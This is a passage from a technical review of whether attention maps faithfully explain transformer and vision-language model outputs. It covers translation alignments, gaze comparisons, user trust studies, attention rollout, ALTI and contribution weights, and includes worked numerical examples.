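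Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used human alignments of 508 German–English sentence pairs. They trained two recurrent systems, one of which also fed information from each attention step into the next. For every English word, they took the German word with the most attention as the system's alignment and computed the alignment error rate:

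$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of links taken from the attention weights, $S$ is the set of links the annotators were sure of, and $P$ is those links plus any they considered possible. A perfect score is 0. The simpler system scored 0.60 and the other 0.37, compared with 0.31 for GIZA++, an alignment program. The system with the better alignments also translated better, with a BLEU score of 27.18 against 23.85.

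The system did not always translate best where its attention followed the human alignments most closely. When the better system produced a noun, 68% of its attention fell on the words that people had aligned with it. For verbs, only 49% did, but the system predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. The remaining attention for verbs went partly to adverbs, auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. *Six Challenges* suggests that a subject or object can help settle what a verb means. For instance, the German "zieht" means "pulls" in "sie zieht den Wagen" (she pulls the cart) but "moves" in "sie zieht nach Berlin" (she moves to Berlin). If a map highlighted "Berlin" for "moves", that would count as an alignment error, although "Berlin" is good evidence for the translation.

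Ghader and Monz conclude that translating verbs requires attention to words other than the aligned one, but their data don't quite show this. They found only a weak correlation between misaligned attention and poor prediction of verbs, which suggests that the stray attention did little harm, but it may not have helped either. Verbs may be easier to guess from the English already written. For verbs, 14% of the stray attention went to punctuation, and the transformer that Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied often attended to the final full stop as a way of taking almost nothing from the source sentence.

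That transformer did worse on the same 508 pairs, with an error rate of 47.7% in its best layer. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also describe how to get much better-looking maps, with an error rate of 29.8%, by using an early layer and matching its attention weights with the English word the decoder has just written, rather than the one it is about to predict. But they point out that these maps reveal less about how the source words affect the output.

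Researchers can also make maps agree with alignments by training the attention weights to match them. Ghader and Monz note that earlier studies found mixed effects on translation quality. They suspect that this training helps with nouns but makes the model lose useful information about verbs. The training itself can explain why such a model's maps agree with alignments, so the agreement doesn't show what the model relies on.

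The human reference has limits of its own. As *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) points out, nobody can collect true soft alignments, because people can't say exactly what fraction of a word's translation comes from each source word. For a finer score than AER, Ghader and Monz divided the weight equally among the words that people had linked. Suppose people link an English word to two German ones, so that each gets 0.5, and the model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The model's loss is then

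$$-0.5 \ln 0.8 - 0.5 \ln 0.2 = 0.92$$

when the lowest possible is 0.69. The score penalises the model for an uneven split, though no annotator ever said that the split should be even.

### Where models and people look

For pictures, researchers can compare a model's maps with recordings of where people looked. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) did this for 4,887 photographs and two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 4. Ten people had searched the photographs for an object, such as a bottle, and ten others had viewed them to prepare for a memory test. Zhang gave the models similar instructions and asked them to name the points they would examine.

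When the object was in the picture, maps of these points had an average correlation of 0.73 (Qwen) and 0.70 (Gemma) with maps of where people looked while searching. The correlations with where people looked while memorising the scene were only 0.15 and 0.16. The points the models chose therefore depended on the task in much the same way as where people looked.

However, these figures are for points that the models named in their answers. Zhang also made maps from attention weights, and they agreed less well with the searchers' gaze:

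| | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Points named, object present | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Attention weights, object present | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Points named, object absent | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Attention weights, object absent | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Scenes without the object are the harder test, because the model has to pick places where the object might plausibly be instead of just finding it.

Even the attention maps' modest agreement with human gaze is partly due to how Zhang built them. Using 54 pilot images, Zhang chose the layers whose maps best matched human gaze during search, then gave more weight to heads with concentrated attention and blanked out two corners that act as attention sinks. These choices are sensible for predicting where people look, one of Zhang's intended uses, but Zhang did not choose the layers for their effect on the answer. The attention weights also come from the model's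 processing of the prompt, before it wrote anything.

A model can pick the same places as people for different reasons. People look behind the plates to find out whether a bottle is there, but Qwen often concluded first that there was no bottle and then listed places where one might have been. During search, the order of the models' points matched the order of people's glances hardly any better than a shuffled order did. Zhang cautions that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism.

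### The right region and the wrong answer

A model can attend to the right evidence and still answer incorrectly, so that attention doesn't show that the model used the evidence properly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the evidence. In several families of vision-language models, the later layers gave much more attention to the marked regions than to the rest of the image, even when the model's answer was wrong. One model made up a connection between "logitech" and "nano receiver" while attending to the correct region. Liu and colleagues think the two phrases had probably appeared together often in its training data.

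*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found something similar with altered pictures, including animals with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier Qwen model, attended to the altered details but still answered incorrectly. The paper attributes the errors to memorised knowledge, such as how many legs an animal normally has. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare two nearly identical images. Sometimes the attention map highlighted the place where the images differed, but the text described the difference wrongly. Lv and colleagues illustrate this with chosen examples, so it is unclear how common it is.

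A model might ignore a patch that gets a lot of attention, or it might use the patch and misread it, and the map could look the same either way. The maps therefore can't establish that these models saw the evidence and ignored it, although the title of Liu and colleagues' paper suggests that they did. *Vision Language Models are Biased* has some further evidence that the information was available, because simple classifiers could recover it from the output of the model's image encoder.

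### Sharp maps and reliable answers

People also tend to trust a map more when it has one clear bright spot than when the colour is smeared over the whole picture. Mann and colleagues tested this belief on three vision-language models: LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. They measured sharpness in two ways. One was the number of separate spots in the map. The other was the entropy of the attention over image patches,

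$$H = -\sum_s m_s \ln m_s$$

where $m_s$ is the share of attention on patch $s$. A map with all its weight on one patch scores 0, and a map spread evenly over LLaVA's 576 patches scores 6.36. The dog in the collar example had a score of 0.32.

Across 3,090 questions, the number of spots correlated at 0.001 with whether the answer was correct (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036), and entropy correlated at −0.012. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) report the same figures in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, for the same three models and number of questions, so the two papers should count as one result.

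Yet the attended parts of the image did seem to matter. When the researchers masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. (They give no figure for Qwen2-VL.)

These results are compatible because they measure different things. Masking tests whether the model needs the content of the patches, while the correlation tests whether the model is right more often when its map is sharp than when it is diffuse. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right whether its map is sharp or diffuse, and masking lowers both figures to 60%. Sharpness then has no correlation with correctness, even though masking the patches lowered accuracy by ten percentage points.

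Mann and colleagues also describe errors in both directions. In about 15% of the LLaVA failures they examined, attention was sharp and on the relevant object. In about 22% of correct cases it was scattered, mostly because the question was about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. Pooling different kinds of questions could make such cases cancel out, but that can't fully explain why sharpness failed to predict correct answers, because it also failed on POPE, a benchmark that asks only whether a given object is in the picture. Its AUROC there was between 0.501 and 0.505. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing.

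Attention contained some information about whether LLaVA's answers were correct, but not in a form people could see. A neural network trained on the model's attention maps from all 32 layers reached an AUROC of 0.725. A simpler classifier trained on the hidden states of a single layer reached 0.956. Asking the model the same question ten times and checking how often the answers agreed gave 0.78.

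The masking result is weaker than the correlation result because the researchers don't compare it with masking 30% of patches at random. Covering almost a third of a picture might reduce accuracy somewhat whichever patches are covered. The drop shows that the models needed the image, but not how much more they needed the highlighted parts than the others. The correlations also measure only how concentrated the attention is, and attention can be concentrated on the wrong part of the picture. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, with between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Mann and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently.

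### Whether maps help people judge a model

Even a faithful map might not help anyone. To test this, Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, chose a task, naming birds in photographs, where they thought the maps did reflect what mattered for the model's predictions. They randomly divided 180 volunteers into nine groups. One group saw only the model's predictions. Five also saw heat-maps, made by a different method for each group, and three saw other kinds of explanation, such as how a picture would have to change for the model to name a different bird.

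The volunteers then predicted when the model would be right. Akula and Zhu measured justified positive trust, the share of the model's correct answers that a person expected to be correct, and justified negative trust, the share of its mistakes that a person expected. Their measure of reliance combines the two. This is a good way to measure trust because someone who trusts the model blindly will do well on the first part and badly on the second.

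The heat-map groups did not differ significantly from the group with no explanation in either trust or reliance. Two of the three other kinds of explanation did significantly better than the heat-maps. People also found the heat-maps unsatisfying, giving them average usefulness ratings of 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations. In another test, volunteers compared three models of different quality on pictures that all three had named correctly, and the heat-maps did not help them tell which model was more reliable.

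Despite the paper's title, none of the maps showed attention weights. The bird classifier was VGG-16, which has no attention layers, and Akula and Zhu use "attention" for heat-maps in general. The paper also gives no figures for trust and reliance in the main comparison. With about 20 people per group, a difference between two groups must be large, around 0.9 standard deviations, to have an 80% chance of being detected, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the heat-maps. In a follow-up with only eight people, reliance grew less over repeated sessions with heat-maps than with no explanation.

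### Using a map to check an answer

A plausible map can be useful even if it isn't faithful. Suppose someone asks a model for the total on a long receipt, and the map highlights a line near the bottom. The person can check the answer against that line without searching the whole receipt. This works even if the model didn't use the line, because the total is printed there.

Liu and colleagues provide indirect support for this use. Using attention maps from the layers that best matched human-marked evidence, they darkened the parts of each image that received little attention. They then gave the model the altered image and asked it about text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs. Across eight models, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points.

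Extracting attention weights from four of those models caused memory problems, so the researchers used maps from Qwen2.5-VL instead. These four models gained 5.8 points on average, and the others gained 5.5. A map from Qwen can't show what LLaVA relied on, but it marked the evidence well enough to help LLaVA answer. It might help a person in the same way, though Liu and colleagues did not test that.

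Agreement with people is also the right standard when the goal is the alignment itself. *Six Challenges* mentions earlier translation systems that used attention to choose which source word to look up in a dictionary. The lookup requires the corresponding source word, so a map that pointed to a full stop would not help, even if it accurately showed what the model used.

Checking works only if the person can judge the highlighted evidence. Most people can read a receipt, but a volunteer who can't tell sparrows apart learns little from a highlighted patch on a wing. This may partly explain why heat-maps helped Akula and Zhu's volunteers so little. A convincing highlight could also make people stop looking too soon, for example if the receipt has a discount below the highlighted line, and a deliberately manipulated map could mislead them further. To find out whether the maps help on balance,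 one could give people a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without maps, and count how many wrong ones they catch. A tool that passed this test could reasonably label its map "check here", but labelling it "why the model said this" would require other evidence.

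## How weights on positions differ from weights on input words

Labelling an attention map "why the model said this" is justified only if the colour on each word reflects how much that word contributed to the answer. But the colour shows the attention weight on the hidden state at that word's position, which also carries information from other words because of context mixing.

Take a text of two words. Suppose the first hidden state is 60% word one and 40% word two, and the second is 30% word one and 70% word two. With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the words' shares of the average are

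$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.57, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.43$$

The map shows a 90 to 10 split between the positions, but the actual split between the input words is 57 to 43. Moving all the weight from the first position to the second would completely reverse the map, but word one's share would only fall from 60% to 30%.

These percentages are a simplification. For a real hidden state, researchers have to choose how to measure each word's share. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much a small change to each input vector altered a hidden state, then divided each effect by the sum of all the effects. They did this for BERT on 408 texts averaging 58 tokens (words or pieces of words). A token's median share of the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after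 the twelfth. At 30% of positions in the last layer, a different token had the largest share.

Yet a trained linear mapping could still pick out the right token from its last-layer state 93% of the time. So a word can be easy to identify from its state even when most of the state's content comes from other words. If the output depends on the content from other words, colouring that position in an attention map is misleading.

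### Tying hidden states to their own words

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried to make the maps of recurrent classifiers more trustworthy by reducing the mixing. They reasoned that a classifier only has to get the label right, so nothing in its training makes the hidden state at "film" retain information about "film". They therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

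$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert_2^2$$

Here $e_t$ is the vector for word $t$ before the network adds any context, $h_t$ is the hidden state at that position, $T$ is the number of words, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A hidden state can still move away from its word's vector, but only if this improves the classification enough to outweigh the penalty.

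The researchers replaced the trained model's attention weights with uniform ones or shuffled them among the positions. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are right. Each score is an average over five runs.

| Task | Ordinary model | Uniform weights | Shuffled weights | Tied model | Uniform weights | Shuffled weights |
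|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 84.2 | −2.8 | −5.0 | 83.5 | −7.0 | −18.0 |
| News articles | 95.9 | −2.3 | −3.9 | 95.0 | −3.3 | −14.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | 90.9 | −9.8 | −14.1 | 91.4 | −39.7 | −43.2 |
| Film reviews, full length | 88.3 | −10.0 | −13.4 | 87.1 | −56.2 | −43.3 |
| Hospital records (anaemia) | 92.4 | −21.6 | −22.4 | 91.3 | −31.4 | −27.6 |

Tying cost little accuracy and made the predictions depend much more on the weights. The reason is easiest to see from the output layer, which is linear. Because the weights sum to one, the model's score is a weighted average of the scores that the hidden states would get individually:

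$$W\sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(W h_t + b)$$

The weights make no difference if every state gets the same score. The ordinary models were often close to this case. In an example that Tutek and Šnajder plot, most words, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. The recurrent network had already spread the sentence's overall sentiment across the positions before the attention step. In the tied model, neutral words stayed near the boundary between positive and negative, so the prediction depended on which positions got the weight.

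The largest drops probably exaggerate the effect. An F1 score falls to zero when a model labels nothing as positive, which can happen after a small shift if many outputs are close to the cutoff. One tied model, which used a different formula for the attention scores, fell from 91 points to 0 on the hospital records under uniform weights. With the same formula, uniform weights lowered the score on the newsgroup posts by 37.0 points for the tied model and 35.2 for the ordinary model, so tying made little difference there.

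A bigger limitation is that a drop shows only that the output depends on the weights. The map can show which words the model uses only if each hidden state also represents its own word. Tutek and Šnajder checked this by estimating the mutual information between word vectors and hidden states, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. For common words in the short film reviews, it rose from 2.3 to 4.9. But most of their datasets did not record which words were relevant, so they could not check whether the new maps highlighted the right ones. In preliminary tests with three recurrent layers, tying often had a weaker effect. On the full-length reviews, uniform weights lowered the three-layer tied model's score by only 7.6 points.

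### Attention rollout

A transformer mixes the positions again in every layer, so the weights in its sixth layer apply to mixtures of mixtures. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace them back to the input, called attention rollout. It uses only the attention weights and one fact about the architecture: a residual connection adds each layer's input to its output, so part of every state comes straight from the same position in the layer below. The method works as follows:

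1. In each layer $l$, average the heads' attention weights to get one grid, $W_l$. Each row shows where one position gets its information.
2. Mix this grid with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, to represent the residual connection: $A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$.
3. Multiply the results, with the last layer on the left: $R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$.
4. Draw the row of $R$ for the position from which the model computes its answer.

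The multiplication follows every path from an input word to the final position, multiplies the proportions along each path, and adds up the paths.

In the two-word example, first-layer attention weights of (0.2, 0.8) at the first position and (0.6, 0.4) at the second would give the shares of 60/40 and 30/70 once the identity matrix is mixed in. Suppose the second layer's weights at the first position are 0.9 and 0.1. Step 2 turns them into 0.95 and 0.05, and the product gives word one a share of 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.585 and word two a share of 0.415.

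Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that read the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. They scored each word's importance by replacing it with an "unknown word" marker and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these scores was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. The first layer's raw weights correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.69, which makes sense because that layer's attention applies to the words before any information is mixed between them.

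Rollout did much worse in a later test on a similar task. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) tested BERT on sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another. They again compared rollout scores with the effect of blanking out words, and found a correlation of −0.10, or −0.07 after further training on the task. BERT is much larger than the earlier model and has twice as many layers, and in the example they print, the attention-based scores concentrated on a marker at the start of the text. Good results on a small model are therefore weak evidence of how rollout will do on a large one.

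### What rollout leaves out

Rollout treats each layer as if it only moved information between positions in proportion to the attention weights. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, list what this omits: the matrices that transform each state before and after the weighted average, the normalisation steps, and the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately after attention. They use rollout to diagnose how attention spreads information and explicitly do not treat it as a faithful explanation.

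The half share for the residual connection is also an assumption, not a measurement from the model. Mohebbi and colleagues, including Zuidema, who helped devise rollout, call it unjustified. Because rollout uses nothing from the output layer, it produces the same map whether one asks why a review is positive or why it isn't negative. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combine the attention grids with gradients and relevance scores for a chosen class, so their maps can differ between classes.

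Depth causes a further problem because repeated averaging tends to make the rows of $R$ alike. Suppose three successive layers each have the grid from the two-word example, with rows (0.60, 0.40) and (0.30, 0.70). After two layers the rows are (0.48, 0.52) and (0.39, 0.61), and after three they are (0.444, 0.556) and (0.417, 0.583), so the two positions have almost the same map. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows and falls here from 0.30 to 0.09 to 0.027. When it is small, the map hardly depends on which position one asks about. They found that the rows grew more alike with depth in transformers trained to predict people's age from blood chemistry, but they caution that this pattern alone isn't evidence of learning.

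Text generators also introduce a bias toward the first tokens, which have more chances to receive weight because each position can draw only on earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour these tokens unless someone corrected for this. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) drew rollout maps for six models, including versions of Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. The maps concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for two different texts. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) also predicts that rollout will perform poorly in deep models with long inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still listed it in 2026 as one of two standard methods for transformers.

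### Tracking the transformed vectors

Much of the trouble comes from using attention weights as the proportions in each layer. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) presents a method called ALTI that replaces these weights but keeps the multiplication. For every pair of positions, ALTI computes the transformed vector $T_i(x_j)$, which is what position $j$ adds to the new state $y_i$ at position $i$ after the weights, matrices and normalisation are applied. Position $i$'s own vector, $T_i(x_i)$, includes the residual connection, so ALTI does not have to assume that its share is one half.

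A transformed vector gets a larger share the closer it is to the total:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\big)}$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose two positions add the vectors (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), which makes $y_i$ = (3, 1), with a length of 4. The first vector is 1 away from $y_i$ and the second is 3 away. Subtracting each distance from 4 gives 3 and 1, so the positions' shares are 75% and 25%.

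These shares replace $A_l$ in the rollout product. On short film reviews, deleting the words that ordinary rollout ranked highest lowered BERT's probability for its answer by 0.074, averaged over several amounts of deletion. Deleting the words that ALTI ranked highest lowered it by 0.317. Since both methods multiply the layers the same way, the improvement must come from better shares within each layer.

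ALTI shows how much of each word reaches the final state, but not what the word does to the answer. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, added this step in ALTI-Logit, a method for models that generate text. The model gives every candidate for the next word a raw score, or logit, before the softmax. It computes the logit of a word $w$ by multiplying the final state by a vector $U_w$. Since the final state is a sum of what all the layers have added, one can multiply each transformed vector by $U_w$ separately to see how much it raised or lowered the logit. The method then divides each amount among the input words, using the shares from ALTI:

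$$\Delta_{w \leftarrow s} = \sum_l \sum_j \big(T^{\,l}_{j} \cdot U_w\big)\, M^{\,l-1}_{j,s}$$

Here $T^{\,l}_j$ is the transformed vector from position $j$ in layer $l$, and $M^{\,l-1}_{j,s}$ is the share of input word $s$ in the state at position $j$ just before that layer.

In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the next word is "time". In one layer, the second position adds 10 to the logit of "time" and the third adds 4. The input word "upon" makes up half of the second state and a quarter of the third, so its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. A map of positions would assign all 10 to "upon" and leave out the 1 that came through the third position.

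They tested the method on sentences in which grammar determines the right word, such as those where "report" requires "has" instead of "have". It ranked the decisive word higher than gradient-based and word-deletion methods did. They also tried a version that skips the last step and assumes each state belongs to its own word. The two versions did about equally well overall, but the full method did better when the decisive word was far from the prediction. This is some evidence that tracing the mixing matters, at least over longer distances.

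Using the transformed vectors also gave more accurate word alignments in translation. On the 508 German–English sentence pairs from the earlier alignment studies, the best layer's attention weights had an alignment error rate of 48.6%, while the changes in the logits had a rate of 26.0%. For M2M, a larger multilingual model, the rates were 96.4% and 27.3%. Someone who saw only M2M's attention maps might think it ignored the corresponding words, but its error rate based on logit changes was close to the first model's. This calculation stops at the encoder's hidden states and does not trace them back to the German words.

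ALTI-Logit does not divide the feed-forward networks' effects among the input words. Mohebbi and colleagues include these networks in a method called Value Zeroing. They set position $j$'s value vector to zero, leave all the attention weights alone, run the rest of the layer, and measure how far the new state at position $i$ moves, which shows how much $i$ depends on $j$. Combined across layers by rollout, these scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the effect of blanking out words, or 0.31 after further training. These were the best results in their comparison, but both are low. The method also takes a lot of compute for large language models because it needs many runs, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using their own method as a debugging tool alongside others.

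### Many maps of one decision

The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single position has 144 maps from individual heads, 12 from layer averages, one from the average over all layers and heads, and one from rollout. That makes 158 maps of one decision, not counting newer methods.

Weights on positions can differ a great deal from weights on input words. If one head has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two words and another has 0.1 and 0.9, their average is 0.5 on each word, which matches neither head. In Abnar and Zuidema's small model, the raw weights in the first layer correlated well with the effect of blanking out words, but in the third layer the correlation was −0.11.

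Abnar and Zuidema also hid the pronoun in two sentences and had BERT choose between "his" and "her". In "The author talked to Sara about [blank] book", the last layer's raw weights on "author" and "Sara" did not fit BERT's choice, but the rollout weights did. In "Mary convinced John of [blank] love", only a third method, attention flow, fit BERT's choice. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes how much could flow from each word to the blank. A researcher who chose the method after seeing the maps could present a convincing map for both sentences.

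Large weights are not a reliable guide to which head to inspect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies that switched off heads one at a time. The heads with the highest average attention were not always the ones that mattered most for the task, and removing some prominent heads caused almost no loss in performance. A single head in a late layer also applies its weights to states that already mix information from several input words. Abnar and Zuidema suggest multiplying that head's grid by the rollout of the layers below, which accounts for the mixing, but someone still has to choose the head.

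The researcher should therefore choose the head, layer or combination before seeing the examples. One way is to set aside some inputs, use them to find which choice produces the map that best predicts changes in the output, and write down the rule. The researcher then applies the rule unchanged to new inputs and prints the resulting maps.

### When different weights give the same output

Even with one head and one layer, the weights may not be the only ones that would have produced the result. Brunner and colleagues call a head's attention weights identifiable, for a given input, if one can work them out uniquely from the head's output. They prove that the weights are not identifiable when the input has more positions than the head's value vectors have entries. If $d_s$ is the number of positions and $d_v$ the number of entries, the condition is

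$$d_s > d_v$$

This allows any numbers as weights. If the alternative weights must also be non-negative and sum to one, the input has to be slightly longer:

$$d_s - d_v > 1$$

An exception can occur when all the weight is on one position. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so the second condition holds for inputs of 66 or more tokens.

For example, suppose each value vector is a single number ($d_v = 1$) and three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an average of 2. With only two positions, with values 1 and 3, the only weights that give 2 are (0.5, 0.5). With three positions, the weights are also unique if all the weight is on the first, since no other weights give an average of 1.

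These conditions are sufficient for the weights to be non-unique, but not necessary. A shorter input can also have non-unique weights if some of its value vectors are combinations of others, as when two positions have identical vectors.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof considers only what a head does with its weights. The head must first produce those weights from its query and key vectors, and with key vectors of 64 entries it can't produce every possible grid of scores. For each of a set of film reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, they built 1,000 alternative grids of weights. All of them satisfied Brunner and colleagues' conditions, but the head could not have produced any of them. The alternatives are therefore weaker as rival accounts of what the model might have done, though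 Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that ordinary attention weights can still be non-unique.

Another response is to remove the part of the weights that has no effect. Brunner and colleagues call what remains effective attention, and it can include negative numbers. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, propose a version that also sums to one. This version can still have negative entries, although they argue that it is always a proper set of attention weights. For example, with values of 1, 2 and 10 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their calculation gives about 0.55, 0.49 and −0.04.

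Effective attention can still correct a map. Brunner and colleagues found that it agreed less with BERT's raw weights as inputs grew from 64 to 128 tokens. In the middle layers, the raw weights had a large peak on the marker that separates sentences. The peak disappeared in effective attention because that part of the weights did not affect the heads' output.

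## How a large weight can have a small or opposite effect

Even when an attention weight affects a head's output, it can be a poor guide to how much its position adds, because value vectors differ in length. For example, if two positions have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and value vectors of length 0.1 and 2, the first adds a vector of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the second adds one of length 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The first position is coloured four times as strongly on an attention map, although its contribution is only a fifth as large.

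### Weight times length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each position adds:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector at position $j$ after multiplication by the head's output matrix $W^O$, before the model adds the heads together. The measure corrects a map that highlights positions with very short vectors.

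BERT has many such positions. Earlier researchers had found that its heads put large weights on full stops, commas and the marker that separates two passages, which seemed odd for tokens with so little content. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 texts from Wikipedia and found that these tokens contributed little. The larger the weight on the separator, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the large weight and short vector mostly cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but their weights were hardly any larger (0.06). BERT therefore discounts common words like "the", and an attention map doesn't show this.

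The correction also improved word alignments from a German–English transformer. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 47.7% to 41.4% for the English word the model was about to predict, and from 29.8% to 25.0% for the word it had just written. The error rate for fast-align was 28.4%. But a large contribution does not guarantee a good alignment. For the word about to be predicted, the layer with the largest average contributions had an error rate of 83.0%.

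### Adding direction

Length leaves out direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction by measuring how far each position's weighted vector extends along the output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

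In this formula, $\tilde v_j$ is the same transformed value vector as $f(x_j)$, and $o_i$ is the output at position $i$. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Contribution weights sum to one, as attention weights do, but they can be negative.

In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the result depends on the angle between the two value vectors:

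| Angle | Contribution of the position with weight 0.8 | Contribution of the position with weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 90° | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 180° | −0.25 | 1.25 |

In the last row, the first position shortens the output by 0.08, a quarter of its final length of 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32. The measure based on length alone gives 0.08 and 0.4 in all three rows. For a layer with several heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone take $o_i$ to be the heads' combined output, so the contributions also show how much each head matters.

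They tested the measure on four text generators: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. For each head, they averaged each token's score over its own position and all later ones, then ranked the tokens by that average. They then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of the text get worse. They did the same for the lowest-ranked tokens. If the ranking is good, perplexity should increase a lot when the highest-ranked tokens are zeroed and only a little when the lowest-ranked ones are.

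On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, contribution weights did better than three alternatives in every model and at every removal rate. Raw attention did worst. Multiplying it by the length of the value vector helped, dividing by the length of the output helped slightly more, and adding direction helped most. The order was much the same on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with some deviation when the researchers removed high-ranked tokens from DeepSeek-7B. LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy for longer on several question-answering benchmarks when the researchers used contribution weights to choose which tokens to drop.

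A regression on LLaMA-3.1-8B shows why direction helped. For tokens after the first, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contributions. Weight and length together explained 58%, and weight and direction together explained 83%. These percentages don't measure how a contribution affects the answer.

The removal tests have two limits. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by the absolute size of their contributions, so the tests don't check whether a negative sign means anything. The main tests also excluded tokens whose vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the vector of the start-of-text marker. When these tokens could be removed, deleting the ones with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. The test treats a larger increase in perplexity as evidence of a better ranking, so raw attention would have scored very well. Excluding these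 tokens is reasonable if the goal is to find which words mattered, but the advantage of contribution weights over raw attention depends partly on that choice.

### Why attention collects on sinks

The excluded tokens are attention sinks. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but made only 14.2% of the contribution. (The paper prints identical figures for a smaller LLaMA model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

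*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks. It reports that in LLaMA and similar models, the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. In BERT the sinks are markers that structure the text, and in image models they are background patches.

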